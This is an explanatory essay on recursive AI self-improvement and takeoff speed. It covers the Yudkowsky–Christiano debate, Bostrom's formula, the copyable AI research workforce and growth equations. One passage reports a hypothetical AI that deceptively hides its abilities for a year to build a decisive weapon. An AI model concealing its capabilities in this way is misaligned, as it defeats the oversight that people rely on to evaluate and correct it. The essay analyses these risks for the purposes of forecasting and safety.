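# Will humans be able to keep up with AI that improves itself? The case for a slow transition and the evidence against it

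## What does it mean for AI to improve itself, and for humans to keep up?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described a version of this process in 1965, long before any machine could take part. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Some researchers think the process could end in an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven acceleration compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Others have long thought that human-level AI is far off and will arrive gradually, and that people will use each advance to keep up with it.

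### How a frontier model gets better

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day, a very large neural network that a developer trains on text, code, images and other data. The developer can make the next model better by using more computation, better methods or better data.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. It rises when chips improve and when companies buy more of them. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives the example of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network whose performance has since become possible to match with about three times less compute each year. Data is harder to quantify. For years developers relied heavily on text from the internet. More recently, as Chan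 and colleagues describe, models in mathematics and coding have generated their own attempts at problems and learned from which ones succeeded, so part of the training material now comes from the model itself.

Compute and efficiency multiply:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a company trains this year's model with 4 times the compute of last year's, using new methods that need only a third as much compute for the same result. Its effective compute has grown 4 × 3 = 12 times, meaning that anyone still using last year's methods would need 12 times last year's compute to get an equally good model. These figures are invented but close to real ones. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better chips, 2.5 times from larger investment and 3 times from better algorithms, get 11.25, and round it down to 10. Better data has no factor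 of its own, but where it lets a developer reach the same result with less training, it usually counts as an efficiency gain.

There is no agreed unit of capability, so a model with twelve times the effective compute can't be called twelve times as capable. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute will bring linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or something in between.

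### What counts as self-improvement

The phrase "AI that improves itself" suggests a program that rewrites its own code, and some of the theory concerns such programs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) presents the Gödel machine, designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, as the strictest mathematical form of the idea. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of itself, but only after formally proving that the change is beneficial. Working systems rely on weaker evidence than proof. One example in the survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) is STOP, a code-improving program that edits itself. A language model proposes the edits but is not changed by them.

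Inside AI companies, models write code and run experiments, and people choose among the results to produce a new model. That model then helps build the next one, so AI can improve AI without any system editing itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, treats this cycle as the defining feature of self-improvement and requires that the improvements from one round add to the capacity for further improvement.

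AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, shows how strict that condition is. It became far stronger at the games but no better at designing game-playing programs. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose distinction *ReSI* (2026) takes up, puts self-improvement within a fixed algorithm in a separate category, and AlphaZero seems to belong there. He keeps the word "recursive" for cases in which each version is better at optimising the versions that follow. Genewein and colleagues apply the term more broadly and treat AlphaZero's training as recursion through data, since each generation learns from what the previous one produced.

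A more consequential disagreement is over how much of the work people may still be doing. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and he includes loops whose gains soon fizzle out. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses the term only for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Recursive self-improvement is therefore already under way by Ord's definition but has not yet arrived by Anthropic's. Ord's definition is more useful for asking whether people can keep up, because any trouble could start well before AI does all the work.

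### The software loop and the hardware loop

AI can contribute to its own development through software or hardware. In the software loop, AI systems find better training methods, produce better data, or improve the harness, which is the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. This doesn't require new chips. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can put an improved system back to work on research almost immediately. This is true of a better harness, but a new model takes longer because, by their account, a frontier training run can take three months or more.

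In the hardware loop, AI helps design better chips or better ways of making them. Manufacturing the chips and building data centres to house them typically takes years, so this loop adds to training compute slowly, while the software loop raises algorithmic efficiency on chips that are already running.

Ord calls the time that one turn of a loop takes its generation time. A shorter generation time can make growth much faster. Suppose two loops each double the amount of AI research with every turn, but one turns every four months and the other every three years. After three years, the faster loop has doubled research nine times, a 512-fold increase, and the slower one has doubled it once. Real loops may well yield less on later turns than on early ones, but this effect of generation time is why writers who worry about a sudden acceleration look first at software.

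### Two intervals that people confuse

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, usually human level, meaning that it can do nearly all intellectual work as well as capable humans. "It won't happen for fifty years" is a claim about the timeline. Takeoff speed is how fast AI then goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, so someone who says "It won't happen overnight" is making a claim about takeoff. Ben Pace separates the two in his entry on timelines for LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, but people often confuse them in arguments.

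Two hypothetical histories show that the claims are only loosely connected. In one, AI research makes disappointing progress for decades, and human-level AI arrives only in 2068. By then the world has an enormous number of chips. AI takes over AI research within weeks, and by 2069 machines can out-think any organisation of people. In the other, human-level AI arrives in 2029, but progress after that is slow. Each improvement is harder than the last, experiments take years, and machines pull far ahead of people only in 2069.

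If human-level AI arrives in 2068 and far-superhuman AI follows a year later, the timeline is long, at about 42 years, and the takeoff is fast. If human-level AI arrives in 2029 and far-superhuman AI takes another forty years, the timeline is short, at about three years, and the takeoff is slow. Both scenarios reach far-superhuman AI in the same year, so a forecast of that date alone could not tell them apart. In the first, people who call human-level AI remote are right for four decades and then have a year to react. In the second, people are surprised early but have a working lifetime to adjust.

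Writers also use different start and end points for takeoff. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom measured it from human-level AI to superintelligence. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) focuses on an earlier period, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The same takeoff could therefore last ten years by Davidson's definition and six months by Bostrom's. Genewein and colleagues set a very high endpoint, a system that outperforms thousands of human experts working together for years.

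### The keep-up argument

The case for expecting people to stay level comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human-level AI is distant.
2. Improvement will come in small steps.
3. Humans can use each step to raise their own abilities.
4. So AI will never outrun them.

*Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, an essay of about 2010 by the LessWrong contributor rwallace, contains something close to all of this. ("Foom" is slang for a runaway in which one small group's AI leaves the rest of the world behind.) Progress towards general AI was real but very slow, rwallace wrote. It would come in modest steps, because each doubling of resources tends to bring about the same gain. Half a megabyte of extra memory for an Amiga computer in the late 1980s had felt much like 2,048 extra megabytes for a PC some twenty years later. By that rule, the twelvefold rise in effective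 compute calculated earlier would bring about three and a half such gains. Rwallace also argued that nobody would stay far ahead for good, since engineers routinely copy one another's advances. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a 2011 catalogue of objections, lists this last point as the claim that humans will keep up with AI by using AI's own advances.

Any one of the three premises can be false while the other two are true. Suppose only the first is wrong and human-level AI arrives in 2029. If the steps are still small and people still absorb each one, they keep up, but they have to begin sooner. A later arrival would give people more time to prepare, but the conclusion does not otherwise depend on it. A late arrival is also not enough for people to keep up. In the history where human-level AI does not arrive until 2068, the first premise is true and people still fail to keep up.

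Now suppose that only the second premise is wrong. Human-level AI is distant and people are good at putting advances to use, but one advance is so large that the AI has improved again before anyone has learned to use it. The third premise can fail even if progress is gradual, because a technique that improves a neural network does nothing for a brain, and the gap between AI and humans widens a little every year.

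The second premise is also ambiguous, because small steps can come in quick succession. An ability that improves by 5% once a year doubles in about fourteen years, while one that improves by 5% once a week grows more than twelvefold in a single year. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a gradual takeoff in which early AI speeds up research slightly, later AI does most of the research, and the last stages take much less time than a naive forecast would predict. To support the conclusion, the premise has to mean that steps will be both small and far enough apart for people to use one before the next arrives. Evidence that AI improves smoothly supports the claim that the steps will be small, but not that they will be far enough apart.

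### What would count as keeping up

In its most demanding sense, "keeping up" means matching AI's ability, so that people, with whatever tools they have, can do what the best AI can do. The term has this meaning in the part of the keep-up argument about humans raising their own abilities.

In a weaker sense, humans keep up if they can check AI's work and direct it. Checking work is often easier than doing it. Genewein and colleagues mention a recent AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a statement about quantum speed-ups, in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. A mathematician who could not have found the proof can still rely on it if somebody confirms that the formal statement matches the conjecture. Most research has no such verifier. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck, and Genewein and colleagues expect large groups of AI agents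 to produce more material than people could read in full. Chan and colleagues also warn that as humans withdraw from AI research, they may lose the knowledge they would need to notice its faults.

In the remaining sense, keeping up means that institutions such as legislatures, regulators, hospitals and companies can respond in time. This is partly what Anthropic means when it argues for an option to slow or pause AI development so that "societal structures and alignment research" can keep up, alignment research being the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Much of what institutions do is hard to speed up. Anthropic observes that more intelligence would not let people hold an election before the constitution allows it, or learn at once what a drug does over decades of use. How much this matters varies by field. Chan and colleagues suggest that in computer security, attack and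 defence could both move at the speed of AI. Defence is harder to speed up in biology. AI might accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one patient at a time.

People could fall behind AI in ability and still do well enough on the other two counts. Drug regulators, for example, do not need to be better chemists than the companies whose products they approve. A laboratory could also understand its latest model thoroughly while the law meant to govern that model is still two years from a vote.

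## Why did some expect a slow transition and others a fast one?

For most of the dispute over takeoff speed, no AI could help with AI research, so there was no data on whether AI would improve itself in steps spaced far enough apart for humans to keep up. People argued instead from the definition of intelligence, the history of other inventions and the evolution of the human brain.

### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

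Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person and could design even better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make (quoted on organism.earth).

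The step about design follows from the definition, but the explosion does not. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself. If the next successors improve by only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, capability levels off about 21% above where it began. If each successor is instead 10% more capable than the last, the twenty-fifth is more than ten times as capable as the first machine. Good needed a further premise, that each gain in ability leads to another at least as large, and he gives no argument for it in the passage. He also needed the rounds to be quick, because at one a year that tenfold improvement would take 25 years.

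Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to supply the missing premise in 2008. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the history of these arguments, quotes his argument that once a system improves itself, the process should either peter out quickly or explode. Growth at a comfortable pace would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, and he saw no reason to expect that. His example was Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Growth was exponential when human engineers did the research, and he thought it would be odd if the curve kept the same shape once the improving computers took over the work.

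Yudkowsky was probably right that an exact balance is unlikely, but when a process is close to balance, it can take a long time to tell which way it is going. If the first doubling of ability takes a year and each later one takes 95% as long as the one before, the first five doublings take about four and a half years, and growth over that period would look close to steady. Ability would still grow without limit as the twenty-year mark approached. Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives a reason to expect one of two outcomes, but very little information about how long either would take.

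### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote the problem as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes on Bostrom's chapter, describes recalcitrance as how hard it is to make the system smarter by applying effort.

Optimisation power rises when the project gains people and money, and again when the system starts to contribute. It falls if funders lose interest or a government restricts the work. Recalcitrance would fall if there were an overhang, a stock of resources that a better program could suddenly exploit. For example, the world might already have far more computers than the program needs, or a huge library of text that the program has only just become able to read. Recalcitrance rises once researchers have made the easy discoveries.

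Bostrom paid particular attention to what he called the crossover, when the system does more of the improving than people do. To illustrate with invented numbers, if people supply 100 units of effort and the AI supplies 1, making the AI twice as good raises the total from 101 to 102, which is too small a change to notice. If the AI supplies 100 units, the same doubling raises the total from 200 to 300, so research speeds up by half. If it supplies 10,000, the doubling nearly doubles the total. The feedback therefore grows from negligible to dominant without any abrupt change in the AI.

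*Superintelligence 6* is sceptical of Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff. It argues that developers had probably used up the overhangs already, and that an overhang can only help once. Growing hardware helps all software, so it is no special reason to expect AI to take off. Bostrom's remaining argument is that optimisation power will rise enormously, first because people become interested and then because the system drives its own improvement. The second of these reasons is the same premise that was missing from Good's argument.

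One of Bostrom's sample curves reaches infinity after 18 months, but he did not offer the formula as a forecast. As MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out, he labelled his equations as illustrations and warned that constant recalcitrance would stop being a fair assumption near the physical limits of computing, if not sooner. More seriously, neither intelligence nor recalcitrance has a unit, so one could explain a takeoff of any speed afterwards by saying that recalcitrance had been low or high. The formula is useful for sorting arguments by which term they affect, but it can't be used to decide between them until somebody finds a way to measure the terms.

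### Many inventors, many small inventions

Also in 2008, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts, later collected in a book. Yudkowsky thought the passage to superintelligence might take from a few hours to a few years. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, recalls that Hanson expected something closer to the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Gears made steam engines possible, and steam engines made railways possible. Different people contributed the parts over decades or centuries, and industrialisation did not happen at any single moment. On this view, a laboratory with a clever new AI is one contributor among thousands. It depends on everyone else's inventions, and others soon build on what it invents.

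Hanson expected the first machines with human abilities to be uploads, detailed copies of human brains running on computers. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, and Alexander thinks this makes Hanson's position less relevant. That seems fair for uploads, but Hanson's point about many small inventions doesn't depend on them.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains why technologies usually improve gradually. A single component often goes from useless to working quite suddenly, but most technologies have many components and work tolerably without some of them, so these small jumps add up to a fairly smooth curve. Early guns, for example, were worse than crossbows. By the fifteenth century the arquebus did more damage and was easier to use, though it was slower to fire and much less accurate. Muskets followed, and later rifles. Progress got much quicker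 during the Industrial Revolution without any one leap.

The essay also describes two ways a technology can escape this pattern. First, so few people may be working on it that a small team can make several breakthroughs before anyone else makes one. The Wright brothers were in roughly that position, and they also benefited from the small gap between gliding and flying. Second, the physics may not allow a halfway version. A nuclear chain reaction doesn't start until all the conditions are in place, so the Manhattan Project produced a sudden change despite its vast budget.

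AI no longer resembles the Wright brothers' case. According to Chan and colleagues, companies are investing a larger share of the American economy in AI than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme took combined. With that much investment, they are unlikely to miss cheap and obvious improvements for long. It is harder to say whether AI resembles the atomic bomb, and most of the later debate was about that question.

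### Before the great self-improver, a mediocre one

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, became the leading advocate of a slow transition ten years after Hanson's debate. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will normally build the worse version first. He also argued that an AI only slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, providing almost as much economic growth and military power.

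The same reasoning applies to self-improvement. AI will help AI research a little, then accelerate it significantly, before it accelerates it radically. In the invented numbers above, AI supplies 10 units of effort, and then 50, before it supplies 10,000, so the acceleration starts early and people can see it. Christiano regarded AI as one more, faster step in a history of growth that had been speeding up for thousands of years.

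Christiano's takeoff is gradual because weak AI already helps with research, and that help also makes strong AI arrive sooner than it would if people had to do all the work until then. For a problem of any given difficulty, a gradual takeoff therefore means a shorter timeline than a sudden one. People who find gradual change reassuring tend to overlook this and imagine that it will also start late.

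Christiano proposed a test that counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At the time of the debates, world output was doubling about every 25 years, or growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. So even in the "slow" scenario, the growth that had been taking about 25 years would happen in four years, and then in one.

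"Slow" is an odd word for the transition Christiano expected. He thought the gap between AI powerful enough for 50% annual growth and AI powerful enough for 100% would probably be years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. In Bostrom's categories, as summarised by the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* recommends "continuous" instead of "slow", since a curve without jumps can still be steep. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes Davidson's forecast that AI will go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems arriving within another year.

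Few people in this dispute were defending the argument that humans could keep up. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes Christiano's continuous takeoff as much faster than any mainstream view. He also put the chance of a fast takeoff, as he defined it, at about a third. One of the two histories in the previous section has forty years between human-level and far-superhuman AI. That would be slow by anyone's definition, and his argument doesn't support it. A visible acceleration would give people warning and some years to test weaker systems and learn from them, but it wouldn't guarantee enough time between one step and the next.

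### Three ways a smooth curve could mislead

*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* recounts an online chat on 14 September 2021 in which Christiano and Yudkowsky met to work out where they differed. Yudkowsky had several replies to the gradualist case, disputing more than one part of it.

One reason they disagreed is that progress may look smooth on a measure chosen in hindsight and still have felt sudden. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, the result is a minor paper, but the same growth rate changes everything in the year it goes from 66 to 200. A dispute about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was about the same issue. The forecaster Matthew Barnett noted that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The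 writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have told from the perplexity scores at what level useful abilities would appear.

Christiano replied that if perplexity was the wrong measure, Yudkowsky should name a better one, such as the money people pay for AI or the jobs it does, and he would predict gradual change in that too. This challenge is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a person who wants to prepare needs to know which abilities come at which point on the curve, and a smooth curve doesn't show that.

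Another reply is that a small change can have a large effect if it crosses a threshold. Yudkowsky accepted that mediocre self-improvement comes before great self-improvement, but he thought it might come only a month before, or an hour. He compared this to a nuclear pile, whose multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. At a factor of 0.999 the reaction dies away, but at 1.001 it grows without outside help.

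The comparison is less alarming than it looks because AI generations may be much longer than a pile's. At a factor of 1.001, a reaction needs almost 700 generations to double, which a pile can complete in minutes or less. If each generation of AI needed a three-month training run, 700 generations would take more than 170 years. A sudden takeoff therefore requires either a large gain per generation or short generations, in addition to a factor above one. Yudkowsky could answer that a better AI, unlike a pile, might also raise its own multiplication factor. Alexander doubted that the threshold existed at all, since a system that can find any improvements will presumably find more given time, and the real issue is how long the next one takes. He added that interns do much of the work in some laboratories while a brilliant professor solves the problems they can't, which suggests that a worker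 can be useful to research long before being able to do all of it.

Yudkowsky also argued that economic output might not reflect the change. Governments can take a long time to approve a self-driving car for sale, but an AI dangerous enough to end civilisation would not wait for approval. Powerful systems could therefore exist for years with little effect on growth, and then have a very large effect on everything. A deceptive AI could make this worse by hiding its abilities. In Alexander's example, an AI's IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon, so its best strategy is to hide its abilities for a year.

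The point about regulation weakens Christiano's test more than his theory. World output depends on how fast businesses adopt a technology and how fast regulators permit it, as well as on what the technology can do. AI research could accelerate smoothly for several years, as he expects, while output keeps growing at 3%. The takeoff would then count as fast by his test, even though the technology had not jumped. This possibility is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes institutions will keep up, because economic statistics are among the things institutions watch.

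### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence that intelligence can have a threshold was the human species. He wrote that chimpanzees share 95% of human DNA, and their brains have much the same design as ours. Alexander estimates that chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and that humans have about four times as many as chimpanzees. The step from monkey to chimpanzee made little difference to the world, but the step from chimpanzee to human brought language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that general intelligence might be like a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". If so, researchers could enlarge their models many times with modest results, then enlarge them once more in the same way and get something that people can't keep up with.

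Alexander tried to translate this into years. Humans took about seven million years to evolve from something like a chimpanzee, or about 1.4% of the roughly 500 million years since animals began to diversify. The same fraction of the history of AI research, which began in the mid-1950s, is about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI could not double the world economy, so a year from there to human level would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. Alexander calls the comparison very forced, and there is no reason why the two histories should be proportional.

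Christiano answered that natural selection had not been selecting chimpanzees for what humans turned out to be good at, since designing technology, doing science and accumulating culture have little to do with a chimpanzee's success in leaving offspring. Small changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could therefore go unused for millions of years. When circumstances changed and these abilities began to improve reproductive success, progress was quick because easy improvements had been available all along. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has no sales department. The day it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but only because management had overlooked something obvious for years. AI companies care about usefulness from the start, so Christiano expected them to make such improvements as they became available.

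Yudkowsky replied that evolution didn't select humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected their ancestors for chipping stone handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains were general enough to build reactors. He concluded that some small change in a mind's design can produce a very large increase in generality. He granted that generality should increase somewhat differently when engineers aim for it on purpose, but he didn't see why the increase should be smooth.

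Christiano argues that easy gains lay unused in the past because evolution didn't select for them, and that AI developers won't leave similar gains unused. The first claim is plausible, but the second assumes that developers can recognise a valuable change when they have one, and sometimes they can't. Chan and colleagues mention the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when a model has a lot of training compute and relatively small gains when it has little. A researcher who tried such a design only on small models could easily underrate it. Investment makes overlooked gains rarer but doesn't rule them out. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which sets out to criticise Christiano's argument, moves only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff and describes its own arguments as speculative.

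*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* replies more specifically that the abrupt change in humans was the accumulation of culture. Other animals lose most of what they learn when they die, while people inherit the discoveries of thousands of earlier lives. AI research has no comparable loss to repair. Developers train each new frontier model from scratch, but they use several times more compute than they did for the last one. If each model uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only about 11% of what the latest one did, so even reusing that effort perfectly would add very little. AI therefore lacks the best-understood cause of the human leap. Some other cause could still produce a leap in AI, but the human case would no longer be evidence for it.

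Yudkowsky could also cite Bitcoin, the Wright brothers and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as comparisons, and Christiano could cite ships, computers and chess engines. Alexander calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", and was persuaded that the chimpanzee comparison shouldn't be given much weight. It seems to show only that thresholds in general ability are possible.

### A workforce that companies can copy

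A simpler argument for a fast transition is that AI can be copied. Raising and educating one human researcher takes more than twenty years. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but the company can then run as many copies as its computers allow. The company that trains the first AI able to do a leading researcher's job will therefore have an entire workforce of them at once.

The copies may also think faster. In a 2013 paper Yudkowsky described a partly imaginary argument with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected Moore's Law to continue at its usual pace even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky asked him to consider minds running a million times as fast as human ones, which would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. They probably wouldn't need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips, although they would still have to wait for factories and experiments. Alexander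 notes that at such speeds the other inputs would decide the pace. The pace of Moore's Law reflected the thought and other resources that people were putting in, and there is no reason to treat it as fixed when those change.

Chan and colleagues estimated the size of this workforce in September 2026. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI alone, they reckon, has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues take that as one researcher's working day. The division is then:

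10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 20,000,000 researchers

Allowing for a roughly tenfold error in either direction, they get a range of 2 million to 200 million, which they summarise as the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Frontier companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

The estimate assumes that AI has reached expert level in AI research and costs about as much to run as today's systems. An AI good enough to replace a leading researcher might use many more tokens on each problem. If a day's work took 50 million tokens, a hundred times the central assumption, the workforce would be 200,000. The estimate also assumes that the company devotes all its capacity to research, although much of it now serves customers. Eight hours of work on a benchmark may be worth less than a day of an outstanding scientist's time.

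Even so, the estimate can be badly wrong and still make its point, because two hundred thousand expert researchers would be many times what any AI company has. It is harder to say how much faster they would make progress. Chan and colleagues mention that additional researchers may duplicate one another's work, that some problems have to be solved in order, and that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. The copies would also have to share a limited supply of compute for experiments. To show that labour matters, Chan and colleagues ask the reader to imagine today's researchers being ten times fewer or slower, and they expect that progress would slow dramatically. They are probably right, but this is weaker support than it seems, because losing most researchers could slow progress dramatically even if having ten times as many might not make it ten times as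 fast.

In the workforce argument, automating research gives more than a one-off boost because the AI workforce can enlarge itself. When its research makes models need less computing power, the same computers can run more researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with research fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would expand the workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by that much.

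A gradualist can accept all of this. Companies can also run millions of copies of weaker models, which do part of the work while people do the rest. The extra labour would therefore start to have an effect before AI takes over the last human task. How abrupt that effect is depends on how much the remaining human tasks slow down everything else.

### What the arguments leave to measurement

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes an interview in which Christiano said safety researchers roughly agreed that progress has "probably exploded" by the time human-level AI exists. He and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about the years before that. Recursive self-improvement implies a jump only if AIs slightly below some level gain almost nothing from trying to improve AI, while those slightly above it gain a great deal.

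Christiano has turned out to be right about the early part of the transition. Present systems write most of the code at the leading companies and are useful even though people still have to correct their mistakes. Mediocre help with AI research has come before anything better, and by more than a month. There could still be a threshold at a higher level of ability, perhaps where AI no longer needs people to choose its research problems. Christiano could also be right about the research but wrong by his own test, which is based on world output, because output has shown no sign of doubling in four years.

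More argument of the same kind is unlikely to help, because the two theories predict nearly the same observations for most of the transition. Alexander wrote that Christiano expected steady growth, while Yudkowsky expected the same until everyone suddenly dies. Three months after their debate, the two finally found something to bet on, which was how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, but Alexander was not sure what that had to do with takeoff. Extrapolating from smooth past progress cannot settle the disagreement either, because both men expected that progress to be smooth.

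Good's missing premise is a better one to investigate because it concerns a quantity, namely how much further progress a given amount of progress produces. To estimate it, researchers have to know how much AI improves when more labour goes into it, and how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Chan and colleagues explain that this requires data on how companies divide their research spending between people, compute for experiments, and compute for running the AI systems that do research. Most of those figures are available only inside the companies.

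## Under what conditions would self-improvement accelerate or fade?

Good's missing premise holds only if the extra research a better AI can do outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Most recent models of self-improvement start from an equation economists use to compare the two.

### An equation for ideas

Charles Jones, an economist, published the equation in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. In Ord's notation it is:

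dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. In models of AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency. L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. At 0.6, doubling them makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some duplicate work and others have to wait for a colleague's result. In Jones's version, λ cannot exceed 1.

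The exponent β (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. AI developers have already used up some easy gains, as Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out. They removed duplicated text from the web pages on which they train models, for example, and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. Nobody can make those discoveries a second time. The effect of β is easiest to see in the growth rate g, which comes from dividing both sides of the equation by A:

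g = δ L^λ A^(−β)

Each doubling of A cuts the growth rate a given team can achieve by about a quarter if β is 0.4, and by more than two fifths if β is 0.8.

So growth keeps slowing if the number of researchers stays the same. According to Jones, technology has still grown exponentially because it allowed the population to grow exponentially too, and a larger population does more research.

### When AI supplies the researchers

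Now suppose that AI does all the research. No company has reached that point, though some report that AI already speeds up their work. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on its compute, C, and on how efficiently its models use that compute, so in suitable units L = C·A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A again gives a growth rate of δ C^λ A^(λ−β). Most models of the software loop hold C constant, because new chips take years to arrive. Whether growth speeds up or slows down then depends only on the sign of λ − β.

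A single doubling of A shows why. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, having twice as many AI researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 1.52, while the harder problems multiply it by 0.76. The combined effect is a factor of 1.15, so growth is 15% faster after the doubling than before it. With β = 0.8, the harder problems multiply the speed by 0.57 instead, and growth is 13% slower.

Since every doubling has the same proportional effect, the growth rate at any later time t follows from the growth rate at the start, g0:

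g(t) = g0 / (1 − (λ−β)·g0·t)

Growth accelerates when λ is larger than β, because the bottom of the fraction shrinks, and fades when β is larger, because the bottom increases. Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, so growth accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

If g0 is 1.1 a year, for example, efficiency roughly triples annually at first. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5, and the pace doubles after about 2.3 years and reaches ten times the original after about 4.1. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75, and the pace halves after about 4.5 years. The table shows how far efficiency has risen in both cases and when the two exponents are equal.

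| Years since AI took over research | r = 0.75 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 3 times | 3.5 times |
| 2 | 6 times | 9 times | 18 times |
| 3 | 13 times | 27 times | 220 times |
| 4 | 23 times | 81 times | 40,000 times |

After one year the three cases would be hard to tell apart, because nobody measures algorithmic efficiency accurately enough to distinguish 2.7 from 3.5 with confidence. Two years later the fastest case would be far ahead of the others. Someone who waits for clear evidence that the loop is accelerating could therefore have little time left to respond.

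Fading is also gradual. With r = 0.75, efficiency is still growing at about 23% a year after two decades, which would be fast growth in most industries.

### The jump at the start

The table assumes that when AI takes over research, progress starts at today's pace and changes only afterwards. But a company that automated its research would probably have far more researchers than before. If it had a hundred times as many, a λ of 0.6 would make progress about 16 times as fast straight away. With r at 0.75 the pace would then fall quickly, but the first year would still bring nearly seven years of progress at the old rate. Progress can therefore be very fast in the first year even when r is below 1 and the acceleration can't last. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025), of the research group Epoch AI, similarly note that r mainly governs the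 long run and that the short run may be more complicated.

That calculation uses Jones's equation where it is least reliable. Economists developed it for economies in which research inputs and technology grow by a few percent a year, but the calculation applies it to a sudden hundredfold increase in labour. The equation implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress, however little time they had. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds, and extra people can't make those rounds happen simultaneously.

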